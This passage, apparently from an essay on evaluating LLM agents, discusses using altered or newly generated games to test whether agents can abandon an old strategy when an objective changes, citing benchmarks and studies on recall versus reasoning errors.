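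Changing a familiar game directly tests whether an agent can change strategy, because the board, the controls and the usual plan all encourage it to carry on as before. However, the altered version may have its own guides, and a good result applies mainly to variants of that game. Changing a game takes less work than building a new one, but it still takes work to find an objective that forces a new strategy. Many new games are also rejected, with only about one in eight of those in gg-bench and one in six of those in GENSTRAT passing the checks.

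Disguising a familiar game can't show whether an agent would give up the old strategy, but it can help explain mistakes. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* argues that if models' errors came from faulty recall, those errors should become more common when the models no longer recognised the game. Mostly the errors didn't become more common, which pointed to faulty reasoning.

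A tester could combine the advantages of changed and new games by generating a game, letting the agent play it until it has a successful routine, and then changing the objective. A second copy of the agent would start with the changed objective and get as much practice with it as the first copy. If the first copy does worse, its old routine is probably the reason, since the two copies are otherwise equally capable. Famous games don't allow this comparison, because every copy of a model has learned from the same guides.

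Unless the tester also trained the model on the game, the habit would exist only in the agent's notes and recent experience, so it might be easier to drop than a habit learned from years of published chess or Minecraft advice. It could still be strong enough to measure. In *Experience Rot*, a single earlier task was enough to make the office agents keep using an outdated field.
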